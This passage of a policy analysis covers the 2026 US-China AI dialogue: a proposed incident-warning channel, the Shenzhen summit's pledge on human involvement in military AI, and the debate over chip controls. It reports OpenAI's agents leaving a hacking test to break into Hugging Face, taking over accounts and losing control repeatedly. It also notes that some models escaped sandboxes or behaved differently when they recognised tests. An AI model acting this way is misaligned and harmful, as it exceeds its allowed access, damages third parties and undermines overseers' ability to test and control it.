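Neither government has named an office to receive alerts. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but an alert could come at any hour and needs a duty officer to answer it. The choice is awkward for China because its internet regulator receives domestic incident reports, while its Foreign Ministry usually speaks to foreign governments, as it did at the Geneva talks.

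The American side has a continuity problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on how they were staffed. A permanent office with career officials would be more likely to outlast Bessent, who may leave when this administration ends or sooner.

Godek and Elmgren want a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the Chinese and US armed forces meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But the military talks still depend on politics. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan,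 and they resumed only in April 2024.

Including industry answers a complaint by Manoj Harjani, who told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable but lacked private-sector involvement. A company's engineers would know within minutes what officials might need days to establish. Some of those engineers would have to be on call and allowed to share what they know.

Bessent has used the words "rapid" and "swiftly" but has not given a deadline in hours. Such a deadline is realistic only if officials may send an incomplete message. China's domestic measures already let an operator who cannot yet establish the cause report the basic facts first and add the rest later. Under the 1986 convention, a government likewise reports the time, place and nature of the accident at once and sends further details as they become available.

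For an AI incident, the sender would also have to state in the first message what type of system is involved, whether it is still running, and whether the sender believes a person directed it. The last point matters most in a crisis. Neither side would have to reveal how a model works, so this would fit Chan's advice to begin with non-sensitive technical information.

### What should happen after a warning

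The September texts provide for establishing the channel but set no rules for the hours after a government uses it. Under the 1986 convention, a government that has given notice must, as far as is reasonable, respond promptly to an affected country's requests for more information. Godek and Elmgren add consultation and review after an incident. Together, these duties would be a sensible minimum.

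In July, MacCarthy and Schonander envisioned regular technical meetings, "perhaps" with a commitment that the two sides would contact each other between meetings about urgent matters. They thought it unrealistic to expect the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that Paul Triolo had proposed. The channel announced in September is close to what they envisioned, because it provides for urgent contact and sets no red lines.

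The harder problem is getting the recipient to believe the message. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could blame runaway AI agents, just as one that had suffered a real accident would. The recipient cannot check the claim, and a single false notice would make later ones worthless. Follow-up questions help because an invented accident is hard to keep consistent, especially if engineers from both sides compare their records.

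Misjudging a message could have grave consequences. Al-Sayed points out that some military and nuclear command systems are entangled with other networks, so AI agents might enter them without anyone intending it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to certain non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Such a chain of events is unlikely, but it is a reason for warnings to reach the military quickly, even if the channel is civilian.

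### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The year's best-documented incident shows how these choices would matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Bessent cited the case on 21 September and held OpenAI's management responsible rather than "a group of agents", as 信報財經新聞 reported in Chinese.

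The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and consisted of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, while Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the two teams then made contact. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its part by 22 July.

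No warning to China was due because the channel did not exist. The table applies deadlines from the two countries' domestic laws to the case. It counts them from two possible starting points, the end of the attack and Hugging Face's announcement, because it is unclear when OpenAI first understood what was happening.

| Deadline | If OpenAI understood on 13 July | If it understood on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
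| 4 hours (China, most operators) | Within hours | Within hours |
| 24 hours (California, danger to life) | 14 July | 17 July |
| 72 hours (New York, from 2027) | 16 July | 19 July |
| 15 days (California, usual rule) | 28 July | 31 July |

Under California's usual rule, the press could have reported the attack before OpenAI's report to officials was due. OpenAI may not have had to file a report at all, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no known damage near $1 billion. The category on deceiving the developer might have applied, depending on what the agents had hidden from OpenAI and how dangerous that was. A government that wants to warn another within a day therefore cannot rely on this law.

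A warning could conceivably have come earlier, because OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the attack in November and alleged that the company had missed warnings and had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)). If that is right, a rule that covered every loss of control would have produced dozens of alerts, most of them about events that never left OpenAI's computers and that Sheehan's border test would have excluded.

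The attack itself is a borderline case. Hugging Face is an American company, so the harm was largely domestic, and it is doubtful whether Washington would have called it a national security event. But Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their open-weight models on the platform, and on 13 July nobody could be sure where else the agents had been. A first message that day could have contained the following:

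- AI agents run by an American company had left a test and broken into a commercial platform that Chinese developers use.
- The company did not believe that any person had ordered the attack.
- The activity had begun on 9 July and appeared to have stopped.
- Investigators did not yet know whether the agents had reached networks in China.
- Chinese network defenders could look for certain traces, and a named office would answer questions and write again the next day.

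Washington would have had reasons not to warn Beijing. OpenAI's lawyers would have worried that an early statement could be used against the company in court, and the Californian lawsuit suggests they would have been right to. Security officials would not have wanted to tell a rival about a weakness before Hugging Face had repaired it, or to reveal how well an American model could hack. Chinese officials already doubted that the United States regulated its companies enough, and Beijing could have published the warning as proof.

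China would face similar temptations if one of its own models were involved. Admitting that a Chinese company had lost control of its agents would help Americans who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

Staying silent is also risky, but mainly when the other side is likely to find out. If Chinese defenders had discovered American agents in their networks before hearing from Washington, they would have had good reason to suspect an attack, and a later explanation would have sounded like an excuse. Governments will therefore be most willing to use the channel when the other side is about to discover the incident anyway, and least willing when the other side could learn of the danger only from their warning.

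## The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026

The November round of the AI dialogue was a chance for officials to write the rules that the incident channel lacked. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on Thursday 19 November, the second day of the APEC summit, and discussed AI among other subjects. As of 5 December 2026, there was no known public record of officials holding a separate round of the dialogue. The known results on AI are spoken remarks by the two presidents and by Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI.

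### What each side expected the round to cover

Bessent gave the fullest American preview of the meeting in his speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, intended to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also promised the direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

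The Chinese preview came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. Foreign journalists follow the account for hints of Beijing's negotiating position, but its posts are not government statements. The account reported three agenda items for the round, which only partly overlap with Bessent's.

| Subject | Bessent | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how dangerous a model is | Comparing methods for testing models before release | Grading risks |
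| Incidents | A direct line for prompt warnings | Rules for reporting incidents |
| Human control | Comparing ways to keep human judgment in command | Not listed |
| Who takes part | Not mentioned | Wider participation |

Testing and grading depend on each other. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both tested whether a model could break into a well-defended network without help, the two governments would still have to agree on which result made the model dangerous. A scale of risk would give them a way to do so. A duty officer could also use the scale to decide when to send a warning, if the governments agreed that incidents above a certain grade required one. The Chinese agenda was the more practical of the two on the incident channel, because it included the reporting rules that the September texts had left out.

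"Wider participation" is harder to interpret. It could mean bringing in companies, whose absence from the channel Manoj Harjani criticised in September, or other countries, which would suit China's view that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. Washington would find companies much easier to accept than the UN.

Bessent's item on testing would matter most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them after release. A shared practice of testing before release would therefore place a greater burden on China's leading developers than on America's. The Americans would worry that detailed results from a hacking test would reveal to Beijing how capable their models are. Officials could reduce that problem by comparing test methods and keeping the results private.

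Neither preview mentioned the armed forces, though Bessent's phrase about human judgment was broad enough to include them. Yet his main claim about AI after the summit concerned military decisions.

Bessent also cautioned that "our interests will not always coincide" and that the two countries would not always approach a problem in the same way. He described the exchanges on testing and incidents but mentioned no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

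*Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two presidents agreed on a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". This change of wording would have interested Beijing, since both governments had published the formula in September as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the first item in Xinhua's list of eight outcomes. Bessent left out "respect", the word that had moved the September text towards China's position. "Balance" comes from his argument about trade, that Americans should produce more of what they consume and the Chinese should consume more of what they produce. Xi used the full September formula in Shenzhen nine days after Bessent spoke.

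### Whether officials held a separate round

According to the September texts, a further exchange on AI would take place "in" or "by" November, and Bessent said that month that it would be in Shenzhen. As of 5 December, no date, delegation leader, readout or result of a separate round was publicly known.

Lower-ranking officials could have quietly held a round of the dialogue in Shenzhen while reporters followed the presidents. In New York in September, similar teams continued talking for a second day, and neither government published much about their discussions.

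Bessent's comments after the trip suggest that no important session took place. He leads the American side of the dialogue, and on 20 November he discussed AI at some length in a CNBC interview. Lawder and Chiacu's report of the interview includes his comments on Chinese models, chip sales and what the presidents had agreed, but no mention of a meeting with his Chinese counterparts on AI. An official presenting the trip as a success would probably have mentioned a productive round. China's account of the leaders' meeting does not mention the dialogue either.

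The governments could instead argue that the presidents' own conversation was the promised exchange. The September texts do not require a meeting of officials, and Bessent had said before the trip that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. But relying on that conversation alone would leave most of the planned work undone. The presidents had trade, Taiwan and other subjects to cover, and were unlikely to compare test methods or draft a form for reporting incidents.

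Later documents may show whether officials met in November. In September, the two governments referred to a "next" exchange, which showed that they counted the New York talks as a round. A future text giving the date or number of a November round would be good evidence that officials met. Until then, the New York talks of 20 September are the last known meeting of officials under the dialogue.

### China's account of the leaders' meeting

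China published its account on the evening of 19 November, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Its only sentence on AI reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

The sentence comes after a passage on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and just before Taiwan. In September, the Chinese readout had given AI six sentences. Several of Xi's points from that readout are missing from the November account:

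- the benefits of AI
- the joint prevention of misuse
- the idea that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more
- the request that they stop guarding against each other

The last omission is the most interesting, because Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Xi may have dropped the request because he thought it would fail, or he may have repeated it and Xinhua left it out of a short article.

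The word "safety" had not appeared in either of the AI passages agreed in September. The change may mean less in Chinese than in English, because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described the subject of Xi's appeal as "AI security risks". A Chinese official could use *anquan* for both runaway agents and hacking by a foreign government.

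Xi again did not say who should have human control of AI or over which decisions. Xinhua presented the principle as Xi's own view. It reported that Trump wanted to keep relations stable and did not support "Taiwan independence", but it attributed no remark on AI to him. The Chinese account is therefore evidence of what Xi proposed, but only weak evidence that Trump agreed.

Two other statements could matter more for the dialogue. Xi said that keeping up the momentum in relations depended on "concrete action" to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. He did not name the dialogue or the incident channel, but both are among those agreements. Xinhua also reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". The plan's contents were not public as of early December. If it covers AI, it could set a regular schedule for the dialogue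 and name the offices responsible, which the September texts did not do.

### Trump's "joint guardrails"

Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Other reports describe the remark slightly differently. In News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump says the two presidents want to cooperate on safety rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails".

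A "joint" guardrail is one that both countries observe, however strict, while a "minimum" guardrail sets a low standard that either country may exceed. Trump may have used both words, or translation may have changed one of them. All three reports are consistent with the presidents having accepted only that some common limits would be useful, without saying what those limits were.

BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into its definition. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so it is unclear whether they discussed systems far more capable than people or AI in general.

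On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes reported. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a limit shared with China need not reduce the American lead or give a UN body authority over American companies.

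Trump's remark was still a change of tone. Two months earlier he had written that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. In Shenzhen he publicly accepted that some limits would have to be shared with China. But he was speaking to reporters and did not say which officials would turn the remark into rules or by when.

The White House published a fact sheet about the trip the next morning, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). Its headline is about money and security, much like that of the Beijing summit's fact sheet. The White House website lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities, which fairly reflects how Trump ranks leadership above restraint.

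### Bessent's account of the military pledge

Bessent made the most specific claim about AI on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent counted this agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

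The two parts of his statement differ in scope, because "any military decisions" would cover everything from choosing targets to ordering spare parts, far more than "major military actions". Bessent used the narrower version again later in the interview, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The narrower version is safer to rely on, partly because he repeated it. The broad version would also forbid things that armed forces already do, such as letting some warships fire automatically at incoming missiles when a crew may have only seconds to respond. Either president is unlikely to have meant to give up such defences in a conversation that also covered trade and Taiwan.

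Even the narrow version leaves a lot open, including what counts as "major". A single drone strike is a small operation, but it could start a war if it kills a senior commander. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid may involve no soldiers or explosions. Two governments could sincerely accept the pledge and still disagree about whether it applied to either case.

The word "launched" limits the pledge to the start of an operation, so an officer could approve an air campaign in the morning and let an AI system choose its targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is weaker than "in control". Someone who has one minute to approve a list of 200 targets is involved in the decision, but can do little more than trust the software that produced the list. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information that person must have, and whether they can stop the attack after it begins.

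Lawder and Chiacu wrote that the agreement required human involvement "and other safeguards", but Bessent did not name those safeguards in the remarks they quoted. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### Whether China confirmed it

Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included the pledge. No Chinese confirmation was publicly known by 5 December. The closest Chinese text is Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control. It is compatible with Bessent's statement, because a principle that covers all AI also covers military AI, but it does not mention armed forces, weapons or operations.

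Bessent is also an unusual source for a military commitment. As Treasury Secretary, he deals with China on trade, not troops or arms control, and it was his job to present the trip as a success.

Bessent described an agreement about military operations, but Xi may have stated only a general principle in Shenzhen. The two sides' accounts also differed in September, when the White House reported that both had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and China's Foreign Ministry then said only that it respected the American choice.

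Alternatively, the presidents may have agreed on the military point and Beijing preferred not to publish it. China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, so Xi had little reason to object. Most likely, Xi agreed in general terms that people should make grave military decisions, but nobody drafted a text. A statement by China's foreign or defence ministry that repeated the word "military" would be much better evidence than another American interview.

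Bessent was too optimistic when he said that competition between the two countries would not affect the pledge. Speed is one of the main military attractions of AI, and requiring a person to understand and approve each attack slows operations down. A commander who suspected that the other side had stopped requiring human approval would be under pressure to do the same. The pledge would be hardest to keep in a fast-moving war, when it would matter most. Neither government has proposed a way to check whether the other is following it.

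### What it would add to the Lima statement

The Lima statement of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new pledge would extend the principle to other kinds of warfare, but in weaker words and with less evidence behind it.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Major" military actions or operations |
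| What people must do | "Maintain human control" | Be "involved" |
| American source | White House readout | Television interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary of the meeting | None known by 5 December |
| Definitions or verification | None | None |

The wider scope could be valuable because a war between China and the United States would probably begin with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, which the Lima statement does not cover. For example, an AI system might mistake an exercise near Taiwan for the start of an invasion and recommend a missile strike on the ships involved. A government could let the system launch that strike by itself under the Lima statement, but the Shenzhen pledge would require a person to take part, who would at least have a chance to notice the mistake.

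The word "involved" offsets some of that gain because it is weaker than "control". Control implies that the decision belongs to a person, while someone could be involved just by pressing a button when the software prompts them. If negotiators ever put the pledge in writing, they could fix this by applying the Lima wording to the wider set of decisions.

On the same day, the two presidents met Putin at a villa in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they said nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

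*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes the three leaders' agreement under four subjects, which are reform of the UN, supplies of refined fuel, limits on international courts and the danger of nuclear war. Human control of AI is not among them. Adding the Lima principle would have required no new commitment from China or the United States, since both had already accepted it, and would have extended it to Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States are each believed to hold more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, compared with just over 600 for China.

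The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still cover AI and nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. A commitment on AI and nuclear weapons would be one of the easier things for such talks to produce, but it would be separate from the dialogue that Bessent leads.

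### Chip controls and the road to Miami

The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to restrict this remote access. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

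Bessent defended the controls in his CNBC interview. He said Nvidia's H200, which Lawder and Chiacu describe as the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" in doing so. The small number of orders fits a July prediction by Chinese commentators that tighter controls would push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

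In the same interview, Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he said was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier he had described a dialogue about shared risks. He may have meant both, since rivals can share some dangers and pose others to each other. But Chinese officials already suspected that American safety proposals were a way to hold China back, and hearing the lead negotiator call Chinese models the threat will not have reassured them.

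China did not call off the meeting over the new chip rules, just as it had not cancelled the New York talks after the American accusations of distillation. Beijing evidently wanted to keep the summits going despite the technology dispute.

Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The known agenda is trade. Lawder and Chiacu expected the two leaders to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the tariff truce, which expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

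As of 5 December, neither government was publicly known to have planned an AI agreement, session or document for Miami, or to have set a date for another round of the dialogue. The summit would still give them an early chance to publish the action plan or put the military pledge in writing.

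## Arguments for and against the dialogue

No date has been set for another round, and supporters and critics still disagree about what the United States gets out of the talks, what it should refuse to discuss, who should attend and whether officials should aim for commitments. Few of them want the two governments to stop talking altogether. Even McGuire, who thinks Beijing uses safety talks to get technology, would accept a regular dialogue if it dealt only with safety and Washington tightened its chip controls at the same time.

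### Does the United States gain by talking?

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made the case for the talks that rests most on American self-interest. In July she told an audience in San Francisco that talking to China shows Washington where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and where it has failed (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If the United States cut itself off, she said, it would lose the chance to understand and exploit China's vulnerabilities.

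Her remark about exploiting vulnerabilities points to a weakness in the argument, because Chinese officials will say less if they expect Americans to use the talks to gather intelligence. Americans can also learn a lot about Chinese AI without talks by downloading and testing China's open-weight models, though such tests can't show how Beijing ranks the dangers of AI or which ministry would decide what to do in a crisis. The American delegates in Geneva did learn something of this kind, namely that their counterparts regarded runaway AI as an academic subject.

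China would also learn from the dialogue, and Singer wants clear limits on what the Americans share. He thinks neither side should reveal its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to work closely with AI companies so that officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets or national security information.

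Another worry is that talks restrain Washington while China carries on as before. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Harding (2026) warned that stability in the overall relationship would favour Beijing if it limited American responses but left Chinese pressure in place. On AI, he did not oppose talks, but he wanted Trump to reject any agreement that weakened controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. He also advised American officials to doubt that guardrails would restrain China if nobody could enforce or verify them. As evidence that China was slow to keep its promises, he cited its soybean purchases and reports that May's Boeing deal was falling apart.

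The AI talks have so far shown little sign of restraining Washington. Washington made its distillation accusations shortly before the New York talks and tightened its chip rules shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. It suspended one export rule, but under the 2025 trade truce, before the new AI talks began.

Imran Khalid argued for shared rules in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) because the United States has also had accidents. He pointed out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the attack on Hugging Face or the takeover of the German website, where OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages.

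Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund just before the Washington summit, lists models that had gone beyond the intended limits of their safety tests, including Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each government therefore has reason to want news of accidents in the other country's laboratories.

In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that the incident channel was unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. For now, he expects at best that each country will understand the other's position on AI safety better. This would be a small gain, but Washington loses very little by holding the talks as long as it gives up nothing else to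 hold them.

If Beijing told Washington about an accident like the one with Kimi-K3 before journalists reported it, Chu would have a strong example of what the talks can provide. Harding's concern would look justified if Washington shelved a chip rule or a sanction to keep a round of talks on schedule.

### Keeping the talks apart from chip controls

In an editorial on 12 November, two days after Bessent's speech in New York, the state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It also asked the United States not to politicise technology or form rival camps. Chinese state media had earlier accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

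A government can discuss a shared danger with a rival and still refuse to sell it the means to catch up without contradicting itself. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements about nuclear weapons but never helped each other develop them. China Daily's complaint still has some merit, because American supporters of the controls openly say they want to keep China behind.

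In May, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies. He wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through cloud services, smuggling them or using American tools to make their own. The lead could then grow to 18 or 24 months, and he argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even if China had to accept limits too. Beijing would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect Washington's better models to catch any cheating.

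Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The company argued in May that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush out products and spend less time making them safe, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. In a September column carried by Jewish World Review, Thorbecke suggested that the strongest pressure on American AI companies comes from one another. If so, a longer lead over China would do little to slow them down.

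Bessent also links the talks to America's lead in AI. He told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) called a similar remark, that Washington could hold such talks "because we are in the lead", honest about the balance of power. But the remark gives Beijing a reason to catch up before making any promises.

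Paul Triolo thinks tighter controls could damage the talks. According to Domino Theory, he objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety cooperation would survive the diplomatic consequences of its proposals. He added that publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks "harder, not easier".

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not prevent China from creating powerful AI.

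Later figures support Mallaby on that point. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, China Daily reported. McGuire could reply that results under leaky controls are weak evidence of what tight ones would achieve. A small difference in test scores can also correspond to a lead of several months.

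But trading chips for safety promises would be a bad deal for Washington. It could not take back chips it had delivered, while China could drop a safety promise at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing. Singer and McGuire both reject such a deal, and so do MacCarthy and Schonander, who would keep chips out of the talks completely. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do, because that is the purpose of the export controls.

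The controls may also lose value over time. Harding quotes an estimate that China's AI industry will have enough computing power in 24 to 36 months. After that, Washington could gain much less from tightening the controls, as McGuire wants, or from trading them away, as Mallaby suggests.

So far, the two governments have kept advanced chips out of their AI talks, mainly because Washington refused to discuss them and China attended anyway. Meanwhile, the United States has moved both to loosen and to tighten its chip controls. In January, the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, but not of newer designs such as the B30A. Around the time of the Beijing summit, a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Fudan University.

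If the two governments agreed on rules for reporting incidents while the November chip measures stayed in force, that would be good evidence that the dialogue can work without concessions on chips. If Beijing postponed a round of talks and blamed a chip rule, or if Washington relaxed a chip rule in the same announcement as a Chinese promise on AI, the dialogue and the chip rules would plainly be linked.

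### Are the right people in the room?

All the officials known to have taken part in the New York talks work on trade or economic policy. In July MacCarthy and Schonander had warned that the mismatch in Geneva could happen again, and urged both governments to send senior officials together with technical experts. There was a rumour at the time that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Triolo thought that such political authority would help only if both sides also brought experts in cyber security, AI and intelligence.

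At a Brookings event in October that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave examples of what those experts could discuss. They could compare ways to judge whether a model might escape its developer's control, or to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. They could also work on better sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which developers run risky tests. Models from both countries have got out of such environments, so sandboxes would be an obvious first subject, but trade negotiators can contribute very little to it.

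China has people who can test AI for extreme risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Official contacts between the two countries' testers are harder to find. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that China was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when governments launched it in November 2024.

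Unofficial contacts are better established. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says those meetings helped prepare the Geneva round. The two governments could draw on people who already know each other.

Bessent and He Lifeng are still well placed to open the dialogue, though other people should do most of its work. They meet regularly and can speak for their presidents. Bessent also has a professional reason to care about AI. Singer writes that he has warned that attackers could use it against American banks on a large scale. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official talks matter especially on the Chinese side, because they give people a "green light from the top", China Daily reported. Without that signal, a Chinese scientist would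 probably take a risk by discussing a laboratory's failures with Americans.

In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed that the two governments organise the dialogue by naming the responsible departments, setting up regular contacts and holding discussions between officials and technical experts. He expects that several departments may have to coordinate because AI affects so many sectors. Singer would also involve AI developers, who know their own models best, while keeping in mind that they have their own interests.

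Either a published delegation list that included model testers and network defenders or a technical meeting between summits would address most of the criticism. The critics would be right if the next round again consisted of trade officials fitting AI into a day of tariff talks.

### Open-weight models and non-state actors

Bessent originally aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. "Misuse of open-source tools" by such actors was one of three AI topics that American media expected at the Beijing summit, according to The Wire China. But anyone can already download capable models, so an agreement between Bessent and He could affect only how developers release later ones.

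Safeguards on open models are also hard to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a July 2024 Biden administration report warning that users can modify an open model without its developer's knowledge or control. They consider this an unsolved technical problem and would welcome joint work on it, but they advise Washington not to press China to restrict open models. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

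Washington would also be asking China to restrict open models when it places no restrictions on its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models. They are also part of China's foreign policy. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, told China Daily that they were one of the ways China helps developing countries.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) is more hopeful. It presents open-weight models as a rare subject on which the two countries share interests and can check each other's claims. Testers in either country can download the other's models and try to remove their safeguards without an inspector's visa or the other government's permission. The article proposes a technical working group, advised by leading developers, that could later draft standards for high-risk open models.

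This would solve much of the verification problem of other AI agreements, but outsiders can run their checks only after release, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous model. A standard would therefore have to require developers to run the same tests before publishing the weights. Outsiders could then repeat the tests to find out whether a company had been careless or dishonest, which would at least make it harder for that company to cheat again.

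The two governments could also make it harder to do damage with a model that is already public. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June discussion among specialists, one contributor suggested starting with biological weapons, perhaps by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a request matches part of a dangerous virus. Screening could stop some attackers whatever model they had used, because they would still need the DNA. The contributor saw a "small but genuine possibility" of agreement, since neither government wants a terrorist group to have such weapons.

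The equivalent for hacking is to repair software before attackers find its flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Mythos model to do this. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries but no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. They agree with Triolo that giving China access is now "politically radioactive" in Washington. The United States could instead warn Chinese network operators about particular flaws without sharing the model that found them. That would be a modest favour, though intelligence agencies often prefer to keep such flaws secret.

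However, limits on non-state actors would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the agents that carried it out. Talks that concentrated on criminals and terrorists would not address the kind of accident that made the dialogue urgent.

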